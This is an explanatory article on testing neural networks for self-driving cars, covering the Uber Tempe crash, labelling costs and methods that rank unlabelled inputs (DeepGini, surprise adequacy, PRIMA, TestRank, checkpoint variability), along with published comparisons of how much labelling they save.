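Labellers also disagree, often for good reasons. If a parked van hides half of a pedestrian, one labeller may draw a box around the visible half and another around where the whole body must be. One may label someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, and another as a cyclist. Written instructions can settle such cases, but new cases keep turning up. Having two people label each image, with a third to resolve disagreements, more than doubles the work.

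Labelling mistakes matter more as the network improves. Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 10,000 images and the labellers are wrong on another 100. The test will show 200 failures, half of them labelling errors, and an engineer has to look at all 200 to find the real ones. This is one reason the companies in the study wanted tools that find and repair wrong labels.

Medical images are even harder to label. Almost anyone can draw a box around a cyclist, but judging whether a shadow on a lung scan is a tumour takes years of training. Even specialists may disagree, and sometimes only a tissue sample or the later course of the illness shows whether it was a tumour. A hospital testing a network on its own scans therefore cannot crowdsource the labelling and has to use specialists' time that would otherwise go to patients.

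### Did the error matter, and what caused it?

Uber's software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Those prediction errors did not have to be fatal, since a car should also brake for a bicycle in its path.

The NTSB traced the failure to how the software handled changes of class. To predict where an object would go, the software used the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions, and so kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. By the time it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than its design allowed. The one-second pause then used up most of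 the remaining time.

An engineer who saw only the wrong labels might have retrained the network to recognise people pushing bicycles. That would have helped in this case, but the software would still have lost track of any other object whose class kept changing. Finding the fault required synchronised records of what each part of the software had computed. Such faults can occur in many cars, because 69% of survey respondents worked on systems that divide driving among several modules, and a weakness in one module may show up only as odd behaviour in another. In these systems, DNNs do most of the perception and prediction, while conventional code usually plans and controls the movement.

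Working out what would have happened otherwise takes even more effort. Volvo simulated how its emergency braking would have responded if Uber had left it on. Herzberg's speed and angle were uncertain, so Volvo ran 20 variations of her path. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. A death justifies an investigation like this, but no test fleet can spend as long on every takeover.

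### Testing again after the fix

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the class changed. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. But such a change affects how the car follows every object. It might fix the Tempe case and cause errors elsewhere, for example by making the car keep predicting movement for something that has stopped, so the team has to repeat tests that the old version passed.

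Lou and colleagues report that a single code change can require hundreds of test cases, which is too many to repeat on the road. Companies therefore run most of them in simulation, and 87% of survey respondents did some simulation testing. If the failure is new, someone may first have to build a scenario for it. In OpenSCENARIO, a widely used format for describing driving situations, a simple scenario in which one car cuts in front of another takes 258 lines of code. About two-thirds of respondents found the tools for building scenarios cumbersome.

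Simulation can also be slower than developers hope. One interviewee's team had planned 20,000 kilometres of testing and ran its simulator at five times real speed, but the interviewee said "the speed of the test is still slow, compared with our expectation". At 40 kilometres per hour, that distance takes 500 hours on the road and 100 hours in the simulator, or about four days for each version. A company can shorten the simulation by paying for more computers and dividing the work among them, since most scenarios do not depend on each other, but this does not shorten the road tests that follow.

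Labelled recordings are easier to reuse, because the labels remain correct when engineers retrain the network and replaying the images takes only computation. But if the company moves a camera or puts its software in a different car, the old images no longer match what the network will receive, and some of the recording and labelling has to be redone.

The number of tests also tends to grow. Ali studied 300 open-source deep learning projects written in Python and found that their test suites became substantially larger as the projects developed. Tests of the model itself remained underrepresented, so a larger suite did not necessarily test the network thoroughly. Ali did not study car makers' private code, but car makers have the same reason to add tests. When engineers fix a failure, they want to keep a test that will reveal it if it comes back.

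Simulation time adds up even when a test suite grows modestly. Suppose a team adds 50 scenarios a week, each taking two minutes to simulate, and runs the whole suite every week. After a year, the 2,600 new scenarios add 87 hours to every run, and running them has taken about 2,300 hours in total. Because each run is longer than the last by the same amount, the total time grows roughly with the square of the number of weeks.

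### What developers want help with

Lou and colleagues identified four common needs from the interviews and asked the survey respondents to rate each on a seven-point scale. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose one of the top two ratings for each need.

| Need | Very important | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for labelling data | 38% | 30% |
| Finding rare and unexpected situations | 35% | 28% |
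| Tools for building complex scenarios | 25% | 26% |
| Faster testing | 24% | 24% |

Developers mostly look for unexpected situations by driving further. While driving on Californian highways, one interviewee's team discovered that its software had trouble distinguishing lane lines at sunset, which nobody had expected during the planned scenario tests. Large companies can send out dozens of cars to look for such cases, but small ones cannot afford to.

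Lou and colleagues recommend test selection and prioritisation mainly to speed up testing. For example, a car on a highway often stays in one lane at a steady speed for a long time, so a team could skip most of that recording and replay the moments when another car cuts in. But faster testing came last in their survey, where 48% of respondents gave it one of the top two ratings, compared with 68% for labelling tools. If those answers are representative, an ordering that reduces the number of images people have to label would help developers more than one that only shortens simulation runs.

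## How can recorded inputs be ranked before anyone labels them?

To have people label the network's errors first, a team needs a score that it can calculate without labels and that tends to be high where the network is wrong. The team can calculate it from the network's response to the new images, and usually also has the training data, earlier versions of the network and some images already labelled. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) notes that this need is greatest for large systems in service, whose operators record inputs as possible test or training data for the next version. A recording fleet collects images for the same purpose.

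Researchers developed most of these scores for classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image. For example, a classifier might sort small images cut out of road scenes into pedestrians, cyclists and posts.

### Scores from the class probabilities

The simplest scores use only the probabilities in the network's output. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, start from the idea that a network is more likely to be wrong when it gives several classes similar probabilities. Their score for an image is

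DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²),

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the N classes. Suppose the network gives one image the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The squares are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.815, so the score is 0.185. For an image with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the squares add up to 0.345 and the score is 0.655. The team should open that image sooner. With three classes the score can't exceed 0.667, which it reaches when all three probabilities are equal.

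The formula measures how mixed a collection is. If a bag holds balls of three colours in the proportions 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, two balls drawn at random with replacement will differ in colour with probability 0.655.

Several older scores use the same probabilities. Maximum confidence is the largest probability, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with uncertainty. Entropy, which Byun and colleagues use, is −Σ p log p over the classes. The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, and images with the smallest margins are ranked first.

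| Probabilities | DeepGini | 1 − largest | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.655 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

With only two classes, all these scores produce the same order, because one probability determines the other. With three or more, they can disagree. The margin ranks an image with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 above one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, because the first image's top two classes are almost equally likely. The other scores rank the second image higher, where a third class is also plausible. Li, Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between the four scores, so the choice seems to matter little in practice.

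These scores need only the network's output probabilities, so a car maker could use them on a perception system whose supplier keeps the weights secret. Feng and colleagues concede that the network has to process every image before ranking can start, but this takes very little effort compared with labelling.

The more serious problem is that a network can assign a very high probability to a wrong answer. If the example network classifies a person in a wheelchair as a post with probability 0.98, the DeepGini score is about 0.04 and the image goes to the bottom of the list, where nobody will open it. Byun and colleagues describe a picture that looks like an ostrich to people but that a network classifies as a panda with 99% confidence, because someone has slightly altered the pixels to mislead it. According to *CertPri* (2023), confidence-based scores become much less effective when a test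 set contains such adversarial inputs, or poisoned ones.

Confident errors also occur without any attacker. Li, Li and colleagues, in *TestRank* (2021), call them remote failures because they lie far from the decision boundary, the line where the network switches from one class to another. They suggest that these failures may result from too little training data of some kind or from a network too small for its task. They also note that a good network classifies many images near the boundary correctly, so a list of images it is unsure about includes many that are not errors.

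### Distance from the training data

One way to catch confident errors is to check whether the network was trained on images similar to the new one. An image's activation trace is the list of values that the neurons produce for it. In 2019 Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed two versions of a measure called surprise adequacy, which compares a new image's trace with those of the training images.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how dense the training traces are around the new one. It usually does this with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every training trace and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new trace. Lower density means higher surprise. The score is normally the negative natural logarithm of the density, so a tenfold drop in density raises the score by about 2.3.

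Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances:

DSA = dist_a / dist_b.

To get dist_a, the computer measures the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the class that the network predicted. To get dist_b, it measures the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class.

For example, a network might have only two neurons and two classes, pedestrian and cyclist. The training pedestrians have the traces (1, 2) and (2, 2), and the training cyclists have (6, 2) and (7, 3). The network classifies a new image with the trace (2, 3) as a pedestrian. The nearest training pedestrian is (2, 2), at a distance of 1, and the cyclist nearest to that pedestrian is (6, 2), at a distance of 4. DSA is therefore 1/4 = 0.25. A second new image, also classified as a pedestrian, has the trace (2, 8). Its nearest training pedestrian is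 again (2, 2), now at a distance of 6, so its DSA is 6/4 = 1.5. The second image ranks ahead of the first even if its probabilities look decisive.

Dividing by dist_b accounts for how far apart the classes are. A distance of 1 is small when the nearest other class is 4 away, but large when that class is 1.2 away.

However, DSA can give the same score to two inputs when one is much more likely to be misclassified. Suppose the network also classifies the images at (5, 2) and (2, 5) as pedestrians. Both are 3 away from the training pedestrian at (2, 2), so both score 0.75. But the image at (5, 2) is only 1 away from a training cyclist, which makes it a likely mistake, while the image at (2, 5) is 5 away from the nearest cyclist and is merely unusual. The scores are the same because DSA measures dist_b from the training pedestrian, not from the new image.

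Both versions require the training data and access to the network's internal values. The tester must also make choices, such as which layers to include. Byun and colleagues preferred DSA because LSA needs more tuning and computation. Even with DSA, their hardware could not handle larger layers. They therefore used only the last layer or the last two, although Kim and colleagues had reported that middle layers could work better.

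A model may also classify an unusual image correctly. For example, it may recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume even if the image is far from everything in the training data.

### Ambiguity and atypicality together

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches to try to catch what each one misses. Their method calculates how ambiguous an image is between two classes and, separately, how atypical it is of the class the network predicted.

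The method takes the values in the network's second-to-last layer and scales each image's vector of values to length 1. For each class c, it measures the distance r_c from the new image to its k-th nearest training image of that class. A short distance means a high density of that class around the new image. The number k is a fixed share of the class's training images, so a class doesn't look denser just because it has more of them.

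The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class. If the two classes have equally many training images, this simplifies to

ambiguity = (r_predicted / r_rival)^d,

where d is the number of values in the layer. The atypicality score is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class, so it grows in proportion to (r_predicted)^d.

Suppose one image is 0.1 away from the pedestrians and 0.2 away from the cyclists, and another is 0.6 and 1.2 away. Both are twice as far from the cyclists as from the pedestrians, so their ambiguity is the same. But the image at 0.6 is six times as far from the pedestrians, which makes its atypicality 6^d times as high. For a layer with hundreds of values that is an astronomical number, so the method takes logarithms before it rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

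score = 0.8 × ambiguity + 0.2 × atypicality.

Li, Chen and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 by trying several values on labelled images set aside from the training data. For a dataset with 100 classes and few images per class, the same procedure gave 0.01. The ranking therefore depends mostly on ambiguity, and atypicality mainly raises some images that would otherwise rank too low.

The rescaling uses the lowest and highest values among the images in the batch, so a score of 0.7 from a fleet's Monday recordings is not equivalent to 0.7 from Tuesday's. A team that wants to rank both days' images in a single queue has to rescale them together.

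### Disturbing the image or the network

A prediction that changes after a tiny alteration is more suspect than one that stays the same. PRIMA, a method from 2021, makes many altered copies of each image, for example by adding noise to some of the pixels, and of the network, for example by slightly changing some of its weights. It then records how the predictions change. If 40 out of 100 altered networks no longer detect a pedestrian in one image, while only 3 change their output for another, the first image should be labelled sooner.

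PRIMA learns how much each kind of change should count. It uses labelled images to train a separate ranking model, which takes the recorded changes as input and tries to put the misclassified images first. PRIMA therefore needs some labelled images as well as full access to the network. *CertPri* reports that PRIMA orders images better than the confidence scores do, but PRIMA has to run the network an enormous number of times.

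Dropout is a less demanding way to disturb the network. This training technique switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network does not fit its training examples too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Byun and colleagues describe a method that leaves it on during testing. The network processes the same image 10 or 100 times, using a slightly different set of neurons each time. The method then averages the probabilities from all the runs and calculates the entropy of the average.

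Dropout also works for networks that output a number, which have no class probabilities for DeepGini to use. If three runs on one image give steering angles of 2, 3 and 4 degrees, the variance is 0.67. If they give −10, 3 and 16 degrees, the average is still 3 but the variance is 113, and a person should look at the image. Byun and colleagues use this method for TaxiNet, a research network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line.

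However, agreement between the runs does not prove that the answer is right, because every variant of the network may have learned the same mistake from the training data.

### Earlier versions of the same network

Training itself produces variants of a network, because engineers usually save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. An image is probably easy if every checkpoint since early in training classifies it the same way. If the probabilities for an image keep shifting from one checkpoint to the next, the trained network's answer is less reliable.

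*Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* uses this history to train a ranking model, which requires labelled examples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rank inputs without labels in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*. For each image, they compare the probabilities at 30 checkpoints with those of the finished network, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

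Suppose the finished network gives an image class probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and an earlier checkpoint gave it 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The differences are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and the distance between the two predictions is half their sum, 0.30. For another image with the same final probabilities, the earlier checkpoint gave 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, so the distance is only 0.02. DeepGini scores both images at 0.185 because it uses only the final probabilities, while the distance also reflects how the predictions changed during training.

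Averaging over the checkpoints gives the image's variability V. Liu and colleagues add the margin M of the finished network:

score = z(V) + z(1 − M).

Here z subtracts the average over all the test images and divides by the standard deviation, so that both parts are on the same scale.

The method's name refers to how it chooses its checkpoints. Late in the training of many classifiers, the internal responses to images of one class cluster around a common average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles, a pattern called neural collapse. Liu and colleagues use the weights of the last layer to measure how equal the angles are at each checkpoint. They start with the final checkpoint and repeatedly add the one whose value differs most from those already chosen.

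The theory fits this selection rule only loosely. Neural collapse occurs in the last phase of training, but the candidates are the last 90% of checkpoints, or rounds 11 to 100 of a 100-round run. Selecting for differences among them will also tend to include checkpoints from before the collapse. The method may work mainly because it samples varied stages of training, regardless of the geometry.

Running 30 checkpoints takes longer than running one network. For the largest network in one comparison, ranking about 10,000 images took 374 seconds, against 19 seconds for the scores based on probabilities. A developer that trains its own networks can easily spare that time, provided it has kept the checkpoints, but a company that buys a finished network usually has none.

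### Known mistakes on similar images

All the methods so far rank an image by the network's response to it. TestRank also considers how often the network was wrong on similar labelled images. If the network got four out of five labelled images of wheelchair users wrong, a sixth, unlabelled one is suspect even when the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.98.

To measure how similar images are, Li, Li and colleagues first train a separate network to represent similar images by similar lists of numbers. They train it on all the images, labelled and unlabelled, without using the labels. They don't use the network under test for this because the test is meant to find that network's faults.

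A computer then links every image to its 100 nearest neighbours in a graph, with stronger links for closer neighbours. Each labelled image gets a 1 if the tested network got it wrong and a 0 if it got it right. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each image's values with those of its neighbours, learns to predict these ones and zeros. Its internal values for an unlabelled image summarise how well the tested network did on nearby images. A small classifier combines this summary with the tested network's raw class scores to estimate the probability of an error.

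Comparing every image with every other would take too long for a large collection, so TestRank does not compare unlabelled images with each other. With 10,000 labelled and ten million unlabelled images, this reduces the number of comparisons from about 100 trillion to 100 billion. In tests on small photographs, the whole procedure still took 20 to 80 times as long as DeepGini.

The labelled history limits the method. In the experiments it consisted of 1,500 to 10,000 images, and Li, Li and colleagues warn that with a severely biased history, the failures the method finds lack diversity. If nobody has ever labelled an image from a tunnel, the history contains no information about how the network performs in tunnels. The method works best when a network's weakness is concentrated in one area, such as a class with too few training examples.

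TestRank is useful to a recording depot partly because it can use the images that the ten people label today to improve tomorrow's ranking. After each retraining, engineers can update TestRank's record of the network's mistakes by running the old labelled images through the network again. A team that has only unlabelled images can still use a simpler score called NNS, which takes into account how uncertain the network is about similar images.

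### What a day's recordings would cost to rank

Li, Chen and colleagues timed many of these methods on 26,032 small images of house numbers, using one graphics processor. The last column of the table shows their times scaled up to the ten million images that one test car records in a day, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of images.

| Method | What it needs besides the images | 26,032 images | Ten million images |
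|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini, entropy, margin | Class probabilities | 0.06 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Ambiguity and atypicality | Internal values, training data | 35 seconds | 4 hours |
| PRIMA | Internal access, labelled examples | 71 minutes | 19 days |
| DSA, calculated per class | Internal values, training data | 9 hours 52 minutes | 158 days |

The 0.06 seconds covers only the sorting and arithmetic done after the network has produced its probabilities. Road images are far larger than these 32-by-32-pixel images of house numbers, so the real times would be longer, especially for methods that run the network repeatedly. However, a company can divide the work among many computers, and surprise adequacy needs much less computation if it uses a single layer.

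People would need 217 hours to check 26,032 images at half a minute each, so even a score that takes ten hours to compute can save time on a small collection. A method that needs 19 days to process each car's daily recordings is impractical for a fleet, but a team could use DeepGini to cut ten million images to 100,000 and then apply a slower method to those. However, DeepGini would already have discarded the confident errors that the slower method was supposed to find. Adding a random sample to the 100,000 would preserve at least a few of them.

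### Why neuron coverage gives a weak order

Some of the earliest attempts to prioritise tests for DNNs copied an idea from conventional software. Programmers often start with the tests that execute the most lines of code, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never executes. For DNNs, researchers counted neurons instead of lines. In the simplest version, an image covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. A finer version divides the range of each neuron's output during training into sections and counts how many sections an image covers.

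Images are usually ranked by coverage in one of two ways. The total method puts the images with the highest individual coverage first. The additional method repeatedly picks the image that covers the most neurons or sections that no earlier image has covered.

The total method hardly works for several of these measures because every image gets nearly the same value. For example, if a network has 1,000 neurons and each neuron's output range is divided into ten sections, almost any image covers about 1,000 of the 10,000 sections, because each neuron's output falls in one section. Another measure counts the k most active neurons in each layer, so every image gets a count of k per layer.

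The additional method cannot rank the remaining inputs once those already selected reach maximum coverage. Feng and colleagues found that, with the measure based on the most active neurons, about 1% of a test set was enough to reach that maximum. In a set of 10,000 images, the method would rank about 100 and have no basis for ordering the rest. It is also slow, because the computation grows with the square of the number of images. Li, Chen and colleagues report that one version would have needed more than 100 hours for the 26,032 house-number images.

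Even a fast measure of neuron activity that gave every image a different value could be a poor guide to which images a DNN gets wrong. In a conventional program, a fault sits in particular lines, and a test has to reach them. A DNN's wrong prediction usually can't be traced to one place in this way. Every image passes through the same layers and weights, and a high neuron output is not a sign of a mistake. An image can activate many rarely active neurons and still be classified correctly, while the person in the wheelchair may produce an ordinary pattern and be misclassified as a "post".

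Li, Chen and colleagues found an exception on adversarial versions of two image collections, where the simplest form of coverage gave the best or second-best order of all the methods they tried. They suggest that the attacks happen to activate rare internal states. Coverage could help someone looking for tampered images, but this result gives little reason to use it on ordinary recordings.

Surprise adequacy is much less useful when turned into a coverage measure. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into intervals and prioritises images that fill an empty one. Once one very surprising image has filled its interval, equally surprising images get no priority. Li, Chen and colleagues ranked images by surprise coverage, and the resulting orders were often little better than random. This is only weak evidence against sorting images directly by surprise.

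### Ranking images for an object detector

An object detector makes many predictions for one image, perhaps twenty for a busy street, and each consists of a box and a set of class probabilities. The methods for classifiers give each box a score, but the team still has to decide what to put in the labelling queue.

If the team ranks whole images, it must combine the scores of each image's boxes. Suppose image A has nineteen boxes with a DeepGini score of 0.05 and one with 0.65, and image B has four boxes with 0.30 each. B ranks first by average score (0.30 against 0.08), because A's many low scores hide its one high score. A ranks first by sum (1.6 against 1.2), but mostly because it contains more objects, so ranking by sum favours crowded streets. A also ranks first by highest score. That method seems the most sensible of the three for a car, where misjudging one pedestrian can cause an accident,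 though it lets a single strange box on a distant billboard push an image to the top.

The alternative is to rank individual boxes, so that a person can check one box without labelling everything else in the image. In the time it takes to label one image with twenty objects, a person could check twenty suspicious boxes from twenty different images. This makes ranking by box attractive when labelling time is the main constraint.

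Unlike a classifier, a detector can also give an object the right class but draw the box in the wrong place. Testers usually call a box correct if the area it shares with the true box is large enough, for instance at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Class probabilities don't directly indicate how well a box is placed. Rerunning the detector with dropout and comparing the box positions can reveal an uncertain location, as it does for steering angles.

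The hardest errors to rank are objects that the detector misses completely. If it draws no box around a pedestrian, a ranking of boxes can't include her. Detectors that produce a probability for every patch of the image, like those of Haussmann and colleagues, still give a value for the patch where she stands. If the detector needs a "pedestrian" probability of 0.5 to draw a box, a patch at 0.4 is easy to find, but a patch at 0.01 looks like empty road.

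To find such a pedestrian, the team needs information from outside that one prediction. The detector may have drawn a box around her in the frames just before and after, or the lidar may have recorded an object where the camera network found nothing. A computer can check for both kinds of disagreement without labels, and either is a good reason to rank the image higher, whatever the detector's probabilities are.

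## How much labelling does ranking save?

The best evidence from a car maker comes from Hyundai. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) studied a network Hyundai had trained to segment road images into classes such as lanes, road markers and vehicles. The training set had 16,549 images and the test set 2,186, all video frames from fisheye cameras on a recording vehicle. People had already labelled every image, so the researchers could work out what Hyundai would have missed by labelling fewer.

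Hyundai keeps its labelling costs confidential, but Kim and colleagues quote Google's public price at the time, which was $0.87 for one worker to outline one segment. With five to ten segments per image and three workers outlining each segment, an image costs $13 to $26 to label. Labelling the whole test set at that price would cost roughly $29,000 to $57,000.

The researchers used a fast form of surprise adequacy to decide which images people did not need to label. It measures how far the network's response to a pixel is from the average response to training pixels of the same class, allowing for how much those responses vary. It processed about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249 for the likelihood-based version, and ranked the images in almost the same order.

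They judged each segmentation by its intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the network's outline and the human one divided by the total area the two cover. More surprising images tended to have a lower IoU. The correlation was −0.46 for lanes, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.72 for the road surface. A correlation of −1 would mean that the order by surprise exactly reverses the order by IoU, and 0 would mean no relation.

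Kim and colleagues then simulated leaving the least surprising images unlabelled and accepting the network's output for them as correct. When they skipped half the images, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones had an IoU below 0.5 for lanes, road markers or vehicles. 972 of the test images contained vehicles, so at most about 24 skipped images had badly wrong vehicle outlines. When they skipped 40%, the average vehicle IoU of the skipped images was almost 0.9. A team that requires a closer match than 0.5 has to accept more errors or skip fewer images.

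The images at the top of the ranking were also sensible ones to label. The most surprising images showed complex shadows, several vehicles at once or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising mostly showed empty road.

However, the 5% figure depends on the network as well as the ranking. If a network segments 95% of all images acceptably, a team can skip a random half and get the same result. Kim and colleagues report no comparison with random skipping, so their study shows that Hyundai could have labelled half as many images with a small loss of accuracy, but not how much of that saving came from the ranking. They recommend a pilot study for each new network, which seems wise because networks they later trained on a second batch of Hyundai images had an average vehicle IoU of only about 0.4. Skipping half of those images would probably have hidden many more errors.

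PRIMA, the method that alters both images and networks, has also been tried on four scene-recognition models for autonomous vehicles at a large motor company, and its developers reported that the results confirmed its practical value. Its results on public data are mixed. Li, Chen and colleagues measured an APFD of 0.854 for PRIMA on pictures of clothing, slightly better than DeepGini's 0.837. PRIMA did worse than DeepGini on small photographs of animals and vehicles (0.700 against 0.772) and on house numbers (0.825 against 0.887). PRIMA needs far more computation, so a company would want to see a clear advantage on its own images before adopting it.

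### Cheap scores against expensive ones

Subtracting APFD from 1 gives, almost exactly, how far down the list the average error is. With an APFD of 0.98, the average error is 2% of the way down, compared with halfway in a random order.

When they introduced DeepGini, Feng and colleagues rescaled APFD so that a perfect order scores 1 and the worst possible order scores 0. On handwritten digits, DeepGini scored 0.984 and the best coverage method scored 0.658. One form of neuron coverage scored 0.023, which is suspiciously low because the reverse order would have been excellent. The method probably ran out of new neurons to cover and left most images in an arbitrary order that happened to put the errors last.

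Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. They wrote their own code, trained 100 networks for each dataset and compared 39 methods, including the obvious one, which subtracts the network's largest probability from 1. They used three collections of small images and one of film reviews, which the network sorts into positive and negative. For each dataset, they also made a harder test set by adding corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors. The table gives some of their APFD values and the best possible value, calculated from the networks' accuracy.

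| Test set | Best possible | DeepGini | 1 − largest probability | DSA | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.925 | 0.386 |
| Digits, with corrupted ones | 0.968 | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.697 | 0.450 |
| Clothing | 0.951 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.767 | 0.413 |
| Clothing, with corrupted ones | 0.861 | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.454 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.846 | 0.709 | 0.708 | 0.612 | 0.486 |
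| Animals and vehicles, with corrupted ones | 0.824 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.579 | 0.465 |
| Film reviews | 0.919 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.265 |
| Film reviews, with corrupted ones | 0.901 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.652 | 0.308 |

DeepGini beat every coverage and surprise method in the table, as Feng and colleagues had claimed. But it had no statistically significant advantage over ranking by the model's largest output probability, which requires no new method. Dropout, with 200 runs per input, did better on the corrupted digits (0.906) and much worse on film reviews (0.604 on the clean set). Ranking the digits took 221 seconds with dropout and about one second with DeepGini.

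Ranking saves much more labelling on some tasks than on others. Among 10,000 ranked images of digits, the average position of an error is about 180, so a tester who labels the first few hundred images will see most of the errors. Among 10,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, the average position is about 2,900. A perfect order would bring it down to about 1,500, because the network gets nearly a third of these pictures wrong. The ranking therefore achieves about 60% of the possible improvement over a random order, compared with 97% for the digits.

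Byun and colleagues had earlier tried three kinds of score, based on class probabilities, dropout and surprise, and found them about equally good. They trained four networks on one collection of digits and tested them on another. On their scale, a perfect order gets 100 points and a random one gets between 51 and 58, depending on the network. Ordering the tests by these scores got between 87 and 95 points, and for the most accurate network all three kinds were within three points of each other.

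They also ranked images for TaxiNet, the network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the centre line. This task is closer to driving, though the images came from a flight simulator with one aircraft on one runway. They counted an output as wrong if its average error exceeded a fixed limit. With 100 dropout runs, the ranking scored 86 for one version of the network and 78 for a simpler, less accurate one. With 10 runs, it scored 83 and 75. High-ranking images included views of an intersection where the centre line was not visible, and an engineer would want to check the output there.

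### The newer methods

Two methods published in 2026 improve on the simple scores, but usually only slightly. Liu and colleagues tested their ranking by checkpoint variability on fourteen combinations of dataset and network, against twelve alternatives, including a random order. Their measure, RAUC, compares the area under the curve of errors found with the area for a perfect order. Over the whole list, their method came first in thirteen of the fourteen combinations. Its margin over the next best method was usually between 0.001 and 0.02, though it was almost 0.1 (0.844 against 0.748) for one network that classifies film reviews.

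For a team with a small budget, the start of the list matters more. Over the first 500 inputs, checkpoint variability came first in nine of the fourteen cases. For a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes and gets 21% of them wrong, the RAUC over the first 500 was 0.188 for a random order, 0.801 for the largest probability and 0.839 for checkpoint variability. When errors are plentiful, this figure is roughly the share of labelled images that the network got wrong. Ranking by the largest probability, the simplest score, therefore raises that share from about one in five to four in five. Checkpoint variability, the newer method, finds perhaps twenty more errors among the 500 images.

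Li, Chen and colleagues compared their combination of ambiguity and atypicality with 22 other methods on four image and two text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions. It came first in 14 of the 18 comparisons and second in the other four. On average, its APFD was 4.6% to 7.9% higher than that of the uncertainty-based methods.

That average includes the adversarial sets, where the simple scores sometimes fail completely. On clean data, the gains over the best simple score were smaller. APFD rose from 0.839 to 0.875 for clothing, from 0.888 to 0.909 for house numbers and from 0.778 to 0.788 for animals and vehicles. The largest gain was on 70,000 encyclopedia entries, from 0.908 to 0.956. The average position of an error in that ranking moved up from about 6,400 to 3,100, which could save a labeller weeks.

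Neither group compared its method with the other's, so it is unclear which is better. Each group also chose the comparisons in which its own method did well. The replication by Weiss and Tonella is a reason for caution, since DeepGini also looked like a clear advance until they compared it with ranking inputs by the model's largest output probability. But both 2026 papers include that baseline, and their methods beat it in nearly every clean test.

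For a company starting from nothing, sorting inputs by the model's largest predicted probability seems the best first step, because it takes almost no effort and gives most of the benefit. The newer methods are worth trying once labelling is expensive enough for a further saving of a few per cent to matter.

### Retraining on the top-ranked images

People also label images to improve the network, but ranking helps much less with this. Feng and colleagues added the top 10% of a set of adversarial images to the training data. The retrained networks were right on 96% of other adversarial images on average, compared with 83% to 85% when coverage methods chose the additions. This result is not decisive, because the networks had classified none of those images correctly before retraining, and the comparison did not include images chosen at random.

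Weiss and Tonella compared the ranking methods with random choice. Before retraining, the networks correctly classified 72.2% of a mix of clean and corrupted clothing images. Retraining with randomly chosen images added raised this to 75.2%, and adding the same number chosen by DeepGini raised it to 76.5%, so most of the gain came from having more data. On the clean test sets, no method in their main results beat random choice by more than 0.3 percentage points, and several coverage methods did worse.

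Hyundai's results are similar. Kim and colleagues trained a network on 16,750 images from the second batch, then retrained it with extra images that contained vehicles. They drew the extra images from the most surprising 30%, from the least surprising 30%, or at random. The average IoU for vehicle bodies was 0.383 before the additions, and the table shows the averages after retraining.

| Images added | Most surprising | Least surprising | Random |
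|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Adding extra images helped, and it made little difference which ones were added. The most surprising images did best in the smallest batch, while random images did best in the largest. Kim and colleagues suggest that variety among the added images matters more as the batch grows. But each entry comes from a single training run, so differences of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

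Byun and colleagues found more encouraging results for accurate networks. They added only 400 images to TaxiNet's 40,000 training images. For the simpler version of the network, random images raised accuracy from 90.5% to 99.05%, while images chosen by dropout raised it to between 99.56% and 99.71%, leaving less than half as many errors. For their weakest digit network, however, images chosen by dropout gave 88% accuracy and random ones 91%. The researchers suspect this is because a weak network still has to learn the ordinary cases. They retrained each network only once per method and did not test for statistical significance.

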